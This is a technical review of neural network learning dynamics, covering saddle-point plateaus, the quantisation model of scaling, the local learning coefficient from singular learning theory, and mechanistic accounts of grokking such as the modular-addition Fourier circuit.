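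In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) turned saddle-to-saddle dynamics into a procedure that predicts when each drop in loss will occur. Nearly all the weights start close to zero, and the neurons are dormant. During a plateau, each dormant neuron turns towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error and slowly grows. The first to reach a set size becomes active, and the active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling. The next plateau then begins, and the process repeats with the remaining error. For one very simple type of linear network, Kunin and colleagues prove that the procedure matches gradient descent with small steps as the initial weights shrink to zero.

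They also applied it to modular addition, where sums wrap round like the hours on a clock, so with 20 numbers, 15 + 9 = 4. They encoded each number as a shifted copy of one template, the sum of three waves with sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves from largest to smallest. According to their formula, the three drops remove 76%, 19% and 5% of the loss. The minimum wait for a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of its size, so halving the size makes the minimum wait eight times longer, other things being equal.

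The theory predicts which frequencies the network learns first only if the waves have unequal strengths. Most studies of modular addition instead encode a number as a single 1 in a row of zeros, which contains every frequency at the same strength. The initial weights then have to determine the order.

Most of these results cover only two-layer networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses how deeper networks leave the first saddle. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Along the best escape direction, one pattern in the weight matrix of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^¼ times as strong as any other, which means at least twice as strong in layer 16. This supports the idea that deep networks also start simple, but it covers only the escape from the first saddle.

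### Sharp changes that are not drops during training

Saddles can also separate networks trained with different settings. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. They then raised the penalty on squared weights in small steps, training to convergence at each step. The error rose in jumps, five of them pronounced, and at each jump the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three networks with different trained weights produced indistinguishable error curves.

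Ersoy and colleagues explain the jumps by two competing minima of the penalised loss, one with large weights and a low error, the other with smaller weights and a higher error. As the penalty rises, the minimum with smaller weights comes to have the lower penalised loss, and the network crosses a saddle to reach it. Near one of the transitions, they measured the downward curvature that this explanation requires. The experiment links saddles to distinct levels of accuracy, but it varies only the penalty, so it does not show that a network trained with a fixed penalty climbs through the same levels one by one.

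Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, describe a transition that occurs during training. Their solvable case is a one-layer linear network that learns a single pattern, starting from random weights. The eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the weights measure how strong the weights are in different directions. At first these eigenvalues fill a continuous band. Training shrinks the random part of the weights and strengthens the pattern until one eigenvalue leaves the band. This change becomes perfectly sharp as the matrix grows without bound, so it is a phase transition in the strict sense.

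For a square matrix with a noise level of 1, their formulas put the transition at the point where training has halved the distance between the network's weights and the correct ones. With a step size of 0.01, this happens after 69 steps. With a noise level of 3, the distance has to fall to a quarter of its initial value, which takes 138 steps. The loss falls by the same percentage at every step, with no plateau or jump, so a transition in the weights can happen without showing in the loss.

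### How many small jumps can produce a smooth curve

A language model's total loss usually falls smoothly, which seems to conflict with learning in steps. To reconcile the two, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, called quanta, that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that frequency of use follows a power law.

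Suppose the frequency of the k-th quantum is proportional to 1/k², and learning a quantum removes a fixed amount of loss each time it is needed. A network that has learned the first 10 quanta still has 5.8% of the removable loss, and one that has learned the first 100 has about a tenth of that, 0.6%. The tenth quantum removes 0.6% of the original removable loss and the hundredth removes 0.006%. Even if the network learns each quantum abruptly, most of the drops would be too small to see in the total loss.

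Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on toy data. For language models, they used gradients to sort predictions into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the power law the theory requires. But this does not show that a model learned any particular skill abruptly.

The quantisation model has been less successful at predicting training time. If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the tenth quantum takes 100 times as long as the first, and cutting the loss to a tenth takes about 100 times as much training. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of network size well but usually predicts too slow an improvement over training steps. The paper suggests an alternative in which the network learns skills one after another, like dominoes falling. With an optimiser that adjusts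 its step sizes to the gradients, the tenth skill takes only ten times as long as the first.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes instead that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. This would also produce a smooth total loss, so distinguishing the two accounts requires breaking the loss down by example or skill.

### What language-model training changes

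Language models depart from nearly every assumption in these derivations. They do not normally start with nearly all their weights vanishingly close to zero. They have many layers, and each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so information can bypass the multiplied weights. Zhang, Saxe and Latham leave open which layers of a transformer would gain effective units at each drop. Training text is also far from the uncorrelated inputs that the linear theory assumes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) points out that most work characterising learned features relies on special assumptions about the data. It avoids these assumptions, but as a result does not identify which features the network learns.

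The optimiser also affects how long training takes to escape a plateau. Language models usually train with adaptive optimisers, which rescale each weight's gradient. In the extreme case, every weight moves at a fixed speed however small its gradient. In the two-weight network with s = 1, reducing a₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 would then increase the time to the half-way point by less than 5%, whereas it doubles that time under ordinary gradient descent. Noisy batches would weaken this advantage near a saddle, where the true gradient is smallest and its sign is hardest to estimate.

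Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that many practical loss curves have no visible steps and that their theory may apply only in certain regimes. A plateau in a language model could still come from a saddle, but its shape alone is weak evidence for one because transitions have other possible explanations. The Bayesian account, for example, explains them by comparing whole families of solutions and does not rely on a path between saddles.

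Even where these models predict the timing exactly, they do not determine how the network behaves on out-of-distribution tests. The modular addition network trained on all 400 possible sums, so there were no unseen sums to test it on. In the linear network, adding an input that is always zero in training does not change any training curve, and the first-layer weights attached to that input receive no gradient and keep their initial values. If a test then gives the input a non-zero value, the output depends on those untrained weights. Two networks that differ only in those weights have the same plateaus, jumps and final training loss, but can give different answers on the test.

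The order of learning can work against generalisation. The error that remains after each drop drives what the network learns next, so if a simple feature already predicts every training label, little error remains to drive the learning of a harder one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, either of which was enough to identify the class. The networks still separated the classes perfectly when the researchers randomised the photographs, but randomising the digits instead reduced performance to about chance.

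## Bayesian theory and the complexity measure drawn from it

Whereas the saddle account follows a single network's weights during training, Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory considers all possible weight settings and describes which ones the data make most probable. On this view, a sudden change happens when one family of solutions becomes more probable than another. The theory also provides a measure of a trained network's complexity, the local learning coefficient (LLC). Researchers estimate the LLC at successive checkpoints to divide training into stages.

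### Many weight settings, one function

In the two-weight network with output vwx, all pairs of weights with the same product vw compute the same function. For example, the weights 2 and 0.5 give the same function as 1 and 1. Roughly, statisticians call a model singular when different weights can give the same function, and neural networks are extremely singular. Counting the weights therefore overstates how complex a trained network is.

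Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every weight setting instead of picking one. After n examples, the probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL(w)), where L(w) is its average loss on those examples. The total probability of a region of weights depends on how low the loss gets there and on how many nearby settings share that low loss. A region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of its total probability, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

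For large n, as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain, the free energy of a region around a good solution is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss of that solution and λ is its learning coefficient. The coefficient is small when many nearby settings do almost equally well. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises complexity, and the first grows much faster with n.

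### How the preferred solution switches

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ 20 higher. The complex solution becomes more probable once 0.01n exceeds 20 log n, at about 19,800 examples. At 18,800 examples the simple solution is still about 7,000 times as probable, and at 20,800 the complex one is about 9,000 times as probable. Increasing the data by about a tenth moves nearly all the probability from the simple solution to the complex one, even though neither solution has changed.

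The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n or don't grow at all, and these can change when the switch happens. For example, a constant difference of 10 between the two free energies would move it by about 1,100 examples.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values of λ and the loss for a small network that compresses six input features into two dimensions. One solution represents five of the features as the corners of a pentagon, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.0687. Another represents all six as the corners of a hexagon, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. The hexagon fixes three weights that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds ½ to λ. With enough data, the hexagon's lower loss outweighs its higher λ.

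### Defining the local learning coefficient

The LLC is the λ of one particular solution w*. To define it, take all the weight settings near w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and in the simplest case

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

In general, the formula also has a logarithmic factor. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. With a loss of w₁²w₂⁴, λ = ¼. Dividing the tolerance ε by 16 also divides the first area by 16, but only halves the second.

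When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, λ is the sum of the weights' contributions. A weight with a quadratic term contributes ½, a weight with a quartic term contributes ¼, and a weight that does not affect the loss contributes nothing. Steepness makes no difference, so w² and 100w² both give ½. In the two-weight network with s above zero, λ is ½ because only the product vw matters.

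### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space of millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead estimate how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights wander around the checkpoint:

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

E is the average over weights w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The second term in the exponent keeps the weights close to w*, more strongly for larger γ. The factor β weakens the influence of the data, so the weights can spread further than under the ordinary posterior. An example with a single weight shows why the formula works. If the loss is (h/2)w² and γ = 0, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives ½ for any curvature h.

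The usual way to draw the weights is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles training with added noise:

1. Start a chain at the checkpoint w*.
2. Take a random batch of examples, record the loss and compute its gradient.
3. Move the weights by (ε/2)(−nβ × gradient + γ(w* − w)), where ε is now the step size, and add random noise with variance ε to each weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the recorded loss stops rising, and discard the records up to that point.
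5. Continue for more steps, average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

Researchers usually run several chains and average them. Bad settings can spoil the result in different ways:

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | The chain explores too little, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors inflate the estimate or make it diverge |
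| Number of steps | The loss is still rising, and the estimate is too low | The run only wastes computing time |
| Pull γ | The chain can escape to weights with a lower loss, and the estimate can be negative | The pull drowns out the loss, and the estimate reflects γ |

A moderately strong pull can also make the estimate misleading. A direction with curvature h contributes ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ), so if nβh equals γ, an ordinary quadratic direction contributes ¼ and looks like a quartic one. The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, but most checkpoints come from the middle of training. If the loss still slopes downhill, the chain can move to lower loss and produce a negative estimate.

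Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where exact learning coefficients are known, and found it accurate. No exact values are available for ordinary networks, so they recommend comparing estimates between similar models. In an image classifier, they found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) were each associated with a lower LLC and better accuracy on test images, even though the training loss had mostly fallen to zero.

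### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the LLC to divide training into stages without first deciding what changes to look for. They estimated the LLC throughout two training runs, placed a boundary wherever its curve briefly levelled off, and then looked for changes in behaviour and structure within each stage. One network was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and no multilayer perceptrons.

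| Training steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use position and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token, and the LLC fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed in the second layer, and in-context learning (using information in the prompt to improve predictions) appeared |
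| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The heads that later formed the induction circuit began passing information to each other in the second stage, before the outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. The researchers detected this with a measure designed for attention heads, and the LLC alone would not have identified those heads.

The second network had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context linear regression. Each prompt contained example inputs and outputs from a new linear rule, and the network had to predict the output for another input. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to predict zero, the best guess without the examples. It learned to use the examples between steps 1,000 and 40,000, but its mechanism kept changing after that. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 the LLC fell sharply, and many of the weights that scale the final hidden state went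 to zero. Performance on typical prompts kept improving, but these later changes made the network worse on an out-of-distribution test that used prompts with unusually large inputs.

The LLC also fell late in training in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025). The main model had one layer with two attention heads and sorted lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The LLC rose for about the first hundred steps, as the model learned to sort. It then levelled off while the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers, and fell as the heads divided the numbers between them. During this division, the loss fell on lists like those in training but not on lists whose numbers were closer together. The LLC fell even without weight decay, so a penalty on large weights cannot fully explain the fall.

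A single LLC for the whole network does not show which part is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) therefore introduces refined versions, including one that varies only the weights of a single component. According to a later summary in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, this version separated the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms were already known.

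### A test in a billion-parameter model

The billion-parameter study compared these measurements with a circuit that the researchers identified separately, by removing and altering parts of the model. It used the 154 checkpoints of the language model Pythia-1B, and the task was to choose the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. The researchers assigned 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and perceptrons to the circuit. To check this, they deleted the directions in which the circuit recorded the open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas deleting the same number of random directions left it at about 58% to 63%.

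The standard sampler failed at this scale. With γ = 100, the reference software's setting, it moved the weights by about three times their typical size at the smaller of two step sizes, and no chain ended with a model that made nearly the same predictions as the original. Most of the estimates were negative because the sampling had in effect trained the model further on the test strings. Keeping the chains near the starting weights would have required a γ of about 700,000, and the loss would then have had almost no influence on them. Anyone using the method on a large model therefore has to check how far the sampled weights move, though this failure does not show that the estimates for networks hundreds of times smaller are wrong.

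The researchers instead made small random changes to one component at a time and required the predictions to stay nearly the same. Within those limits the loss was very close to a parabola, so the estimate captured almost nothing beyond ordinary curvature, even though a main reason for preferring the LLC to curvature is that it distinguishes quadratic directions from flatter ones. The estimate also never settled on a fixed value. Over the upper part of the range studied, raising the factor that corresponds to nβ a hundredfold raised the estimate about sixteenfold. The number of constrained directions in this model therefore depends partly on where the researcher sets the threshold.

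At the final checkpoint, removing components with higher LLC estimates tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation). On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

During training, changes in a component's average curvature correlated with changes in the effect of removing it. The median correlation was 0.51 after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. But it was almost the same, 0.50, when the researchers replaced the component's own removal effect with the typical effect for the whole model. Average curvature therefore mostly reflects a trend shared by all the components, and is weak evidence about when a particular circuit forms.

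An estimate closer to the theoretical LLC, which counts constrained directions, was more specific to individual components. Its changes followed changes in the removal effect outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all inside it (0.09). The study attributes this to circuit components growing stronger along directions already constrained. For example, if a component outputs sθ, where θ is its weight and s is a fixed scale, λ is ½ for every non-zero s, but removing the component has a far larger effect when s is large. A count of constrained directions can therefore stay the same while a circuit strengthens after it has formed.

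These results come from one model, Pythia-1B, and one artificial task. The model learned the task gradually and only partly, reaching 59.5% accuracy, so the study does not test whether the LLC can mark a sudden jump.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning

The free-energy formula describes a posterior distribution over all the weights, whereas gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. In the formula, n is the number of examples, not the number of steps. The two grow together if a network sees each example only once, but even then its weights can't move to a better region just because that region has become more probable. Lau and colleagues say the LLC's role in favouring some solutions over others is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it also applies to SGD. Hoogland and colleagues also call the connection an analogy.

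The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts of plateaus can differ. In the two-layer linear network, the plateau depends on how small the starting weights are, but the free-energy formula has no term for them. The network with six features has a third solution with the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss, 0.0618, so the formula's two main terms always give it a higher free energy than the hexagon. Gradient descent could still linger near this solution because the gradient there is zero.

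There is some evidence for a connection. Hoogland and colleagues cite *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* as finding that both Bayesian learning and SGD switch rapidly between solutions in such small networks, and that the estimated LLC changes at the switches. Researchers have also used the trade-off between loss and complexity to explain why one solution to in-context regression appears and is later replaced by another.

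The late falls in the LLC are harder to explain, because the standard Bayesian example and the saddle account both describe networks that become more complex as they learn. The falls do not contradict the free energy formula, since a lower λ at the same loss would reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full theoretical account is still missing.

### What matching stages to events can establish

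Hoogland and colleagues identified the stages from the LLC curve and then searched for events to explain them. The stages cover the whole run, so every event falls into one, and a researcher who tries enough measures will probably find something that changes in each. Events that coincide with the boundaries are more informative. Around the first boundary, the language model's predictions came closest to the statistics of token pairs. The regression model's predictions came closest to zero slightly after its first boundary. The researchers also placed the boundaries by a fixed rule and found similar ones with other seeds, which left less room to choose convenient ones.

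Still, the researchers found no significant change in the last stage of either network, and these studies made no predictions in advance. They also do not establish a causal link, as Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether the corresponding stage disappears from the LLC curve.

### Why a low LLC does not guarantee generalisation

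The LLC measures the complexity of a solution for a particular network, which may differ from the complexity of the rule the network has learned. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is ½ for the simple rule and 1/16 for the lookup table, so by this measure the table is simpler. They consider the example contrived and conjecture that the LLC may track the complexity of the rule more closely in real networks.

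The LLC also depends on the distribution of the data. Weights attached to an input that is always zero in training add nothing to the LLC, so linear networks that differ only in those weights have the same LLC, even if they give different answers on an out-of-distribution test.

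## Small networks taken apart to explain delayed generalisation

To find out which computation a network has learned, researchers have to take it apart, because a complexity measure such as the LLC does not identify the computation. This is easiest when the network is small and the task has exact answers. Much of this work concerns grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated progress measures, which track the formation of a circuit using numbers computed from the network's internals.

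### Late generalisation on small arithmetic tables

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in arithmetic tables. Every number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They trained the networks on a random part of each table and tested them on the rest.

Their best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap round. The network answered the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect. The loss on these unseen equations rose for much of that time, so it gave no sign that more training would help.

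The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a table of permutations, when the training set held 25–30% of the equations, each one-point reduction in that share increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, a five-point reduction would make the wait about five to eight times as long. With large training sets, the network improved on the training and held-out equations together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to training. But the million-step run used no weight decay, which is hard to reconcile with some explanations of grokking.

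When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle.

### The circuit for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a circle is for. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 perceptron neurons on addition modulo 113, using strong weight decay. Every gradient step used the whole training set, which held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted the training pairs early and generalised after about 10,000 steps.

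If 113 numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, each number is an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn brings you back to the start, which takes care of the wrapping. The network does this at several frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is the number of turns that the full set of numbers makes around the circle:

1. The embedding, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
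2. The attention heads and the perceptron multiply and combine these to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching expression for sin(w(a + b)).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The score for c is the sum of these cosines over all the frequencies in use.

The main network used the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. If each frequency has equal weight, three of the possible answers score as follows.

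| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 9 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |

With k = 14 alone, the network could barely distinguish 9 from 17. The other frequencies separate them because only the correct answer maximises every cosine.

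### Evidence that the network uses this circuit

The embedding had substantial waves at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. But a formula can fit a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation. Between the perceptron and the scores, the circuit should need only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

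| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of 4.73. Removing everything except those directions slightly improved its performance, presumably because the rest was mostly noise.

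Four more runs with other seeds learned the same procedure but used three or four frequencies each, and different ones.

### Watching the circuit grow

After identifying the finished circuit, Nanda and colleagues used two progress measures to re-examine training. Restricted loss is calculated with only the key frequencies kept in the scores, so it measures how well the circuit would do alone. Excluded loss is calculated on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed, so it measures how well the network could do by memorisation.

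| Steps | Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Clean-up | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The rise in excluded loss during the plateau is the most informative entry because it shows that the training answers, while still correct, depended increasingly on the circuit and less on memorisation.

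Test performance can stay poor during this period because the memorising components also produce wrong answers for unseen pairs. Suppose that on one such pair they give a wrong answer a score of 10, while the circuit gives the right answer a score of 6, so the network answers wrongly. If weight decay then reduces the 10 to 5, the network answers correctly, although the circuit has not changed. This matches the timing in the main run, where the sum of squared weights fell sharply during clean-up. Using the jump in test performance to date the circuit's formation would have placed it thousands of steps too late.

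In all five runs memorisation was complete by about step 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and clean-up varied. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the measures do not predict this timing. The measures can also be calculated only after training, when the key frequencies are known. Taking the largest excluded loss over all 56 frequencies avoids that problem, but a researcher still has to know that the network computes with waves.

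### The sudden change and the delay have separate causes

A network can improve suddenly without grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition with new random examples at every step. The network almost never saw the same sum twice, so training and test loss matched, and both fell in bursts as it learned successive digits of the answer. When they restricted training to 700 fixed examples, test loss lagged far behind training loss. They found the same contrast on a task that requires induction heads. Limited data caused the gap between training and test performance, but the improvement was sudden either way.

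In modular addition, whether and when the network generalised depended on the amount of training data. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, it failed to generalise within 40,000 steps. With 30–50% it grokked, and with 60% or more it generalised without delay.

Nanda and colleagues also found that their network grokked only with some form of regularisation, which pushes training towards simpler or more robust solutions. Without it, the network's excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that no circuit was forming. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay. Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay, but in a different network and in a run 25 times as long as Nanda's main one.

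### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that a network that already fits its training data switches to a generalising circuit because that circuit is more efficient. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from a small parameter norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). The ordinary loss falls as the scores for correct answers rise, which takes larger weights, while weight decay penalises large weights. Because the generalising circuit reaches the same confidence with a smaller norm, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the less efficient one.

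Grokking also requires the efficient circuit to be learned more slowly. Varma and colleagues built a simulation from two lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training set. They slowed the first by making its strength the product of two weights that started very small, much as in the two-weight network described earlier. The simulation grokked, but it stopped doing so when they made both tables equally fast to learn or made the generalising one less efficient.

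The theory also explains why dataset size matters. A memorising circuit has to store every example, so the squared weight norm it needs grows with the training set, whereas a circuit that computes the sum needs the same norm for any number of examples. Suppose that reaching a certain confidence takes a squared norm of 40 for the generalising circuit and 0.02 per example for the memorising one. The two circuits then need the same norm at 2,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size, and weight decay favours memorisation below it.

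Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on addition modulo 113:

- **Efficiency.** They produced networks that could only memorise by giving them random labels, and networks dominated by the generalising circuit by training on large datasets. For a given score, the norm grew with the dataset in the memorising networks and stayed constant in the others, though it varied a lot between seeds.
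- **Ungrokking.** They took a network that had generalised perfectly and went on training it on a small subset of the same data. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to almost zero. The network forgot the rule without seeing a single new or contradictory example.
- **No effect of the strength of weight decay.** A stronger penalty makes both circuits more expensive, so it should leave the critical size where it is. The curves of accuracy against subset size almost perfectly overlapped for different strengths.
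- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, some networks should improve late but only partly. Out of 200 runs, at least six ended this way, one of them at 83% accuracy.

Ungrokking is the strongest of these results, because nobody had reported it before and the theory predicts when it should happen. It also suggests that a network may keep a generalising circuit only while its training data make that circuit more efficient than memorising.

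The evidence from semi-grokking is weaker. The theory allowed for it but did not require it, since one circuit could also have dominated completely. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with more training.

They call their explanation's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation. They suggest that gradient descent itself mildly favours efficient circuits, so grokking without weight decay would be slower but still possible. They also leave open why the generalising circuit takes longer to learn.

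### Weight norm and representations

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay to the size of the weights. Plotted against the weight norm, training loss is typically L-shaped, low for all sufficiently large norms, while test loss is U-shaped, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data immediately and still be far from that range, so it generalises only after weight decay has shrunk its weights.

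If this explanation is right, controlling the weight norm should control grokking. Liu and colleagues induced grokking in networks trained on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. They attribute the unusually long delays in arithmetic to representation learning, because the network has to find a useful arrangement of its symbols before it can generalise. Varma and colleagues accept that large initial weights can cause the slow learning that grokking needs, but expect a different cause in arithmetic.

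### From lazy training to feature learning

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to explanations of grokking based on shrinking weights. A two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent, with no weight decay, grokked even though its weight norm rose.

They propose that the network starts in the lazy regime, where its output is nearly a linear function of the changes in its weights:

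f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀).

In the early, lazy regime, the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) at the initial weights w₀ acts as a fixed set of features, and training changes only how the network combines them. In the later, rich regime, the features themselves change. A network groks if its initial features suit the task badly, it starts in the lazy regime, and it has enough data to generalise eventually but not so much that test loss falls along with training loss.

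Their solvable example shows why delayed generalisation requires an amount of data within a certain range. The target is the square of one unknown combination of D inputs. Networks with fixed features need on the order of D² examples to learn it, whereas networks that learn features can do so from on the order of D. If D is 100, those numbers are roughly 10,000 and 100, ignoring constants. Between them, a lazy network can fit the training set but cannot generalise until its features change.

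The theory predicts that multiplying the network's output by a constant α will control the delay. When α is 1,000, the output before scaling only has to change by 0.001 to change the final output by 1, so the weights barely move and the features stay as they were. A small α forces the weights to move further. Kumar and colleagues adjusted α in Nanda's transformer and in a network that recognises handwritten digits, and the delay shrank continuously until it vanished. In the digit network, they did this without changing the initial weight norm. They conclude that the norm mattered in earlier experiments because large initial weights also make a network lazy.

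Later theory connects this account with weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution, then a slow drift towards smaller weights. It also reports that the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp without weight decay. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as the result of a badly chosen starting point, and as avoidable by starting in the rich regime.

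But feature learning cannot explain every case. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression, which has no internal features to learn.

### Grokking with other penalties

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) give a more general account that covers such cases. They replaced weight decay with penalties that favour other kinds of simplicity. One penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero. Another, the nuclear norm, favours weight matrices built from few independent patterns. A small network trained on addition modulo 97 grokked with either penalty. With the absolute-value penalty, its ordinary weight norm increased even as it generalised.

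Under certain conditions, the network provably first fits the data near its starting point and then needs a number of additional steps proportional to 1/(αβ), where α is now the learning rate and β is the strength of the penalty. Halving either α or β doubles the number of additional steps. Whether the network then generalises depends on whether the penalty favours the right kind of solution.

In one linear example, the task is to recover 100 unknown numbers, only five of them non-zero, from 30 measurements. Infinitely many answers fit the measurements, but the absolute-value penalty slowly leads to the correct one. With ordinary weight decay and large initial values, the test error also drops abruptly, but the model never finds the correct numbers. A late drop in test error is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned the underlying rule.

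This result seems to conflict with the finding by Nanda and colleagues that their transformer never grokked with the absolute-value penalty. They suspected that this penalty concentrates the computation in few neurons, while the circuit of waves needs many. Alternatively, their penalties may have been too strong for the theorem to apply, since it assumes a small β.

### How far the explanations agree

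In most of these accounts, the network quickly finds a solution that fits the training data, and a slower influence then moves it to another. The accounts differ on what that influence is. Circuit efficiency explains which solution prevails and why removing data can reverse the outcome, a reversal the lazy-to-rich account does not predict by itself. The lazy-to-rich account gives a reason for the slow start, which circuit efficiency takes as given. The two are compatible, at least in networks with weight decay. A falling weight norm no longer looks like a general cause of grokking, because several networks have grokked while their norm rose. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal relationship between the norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

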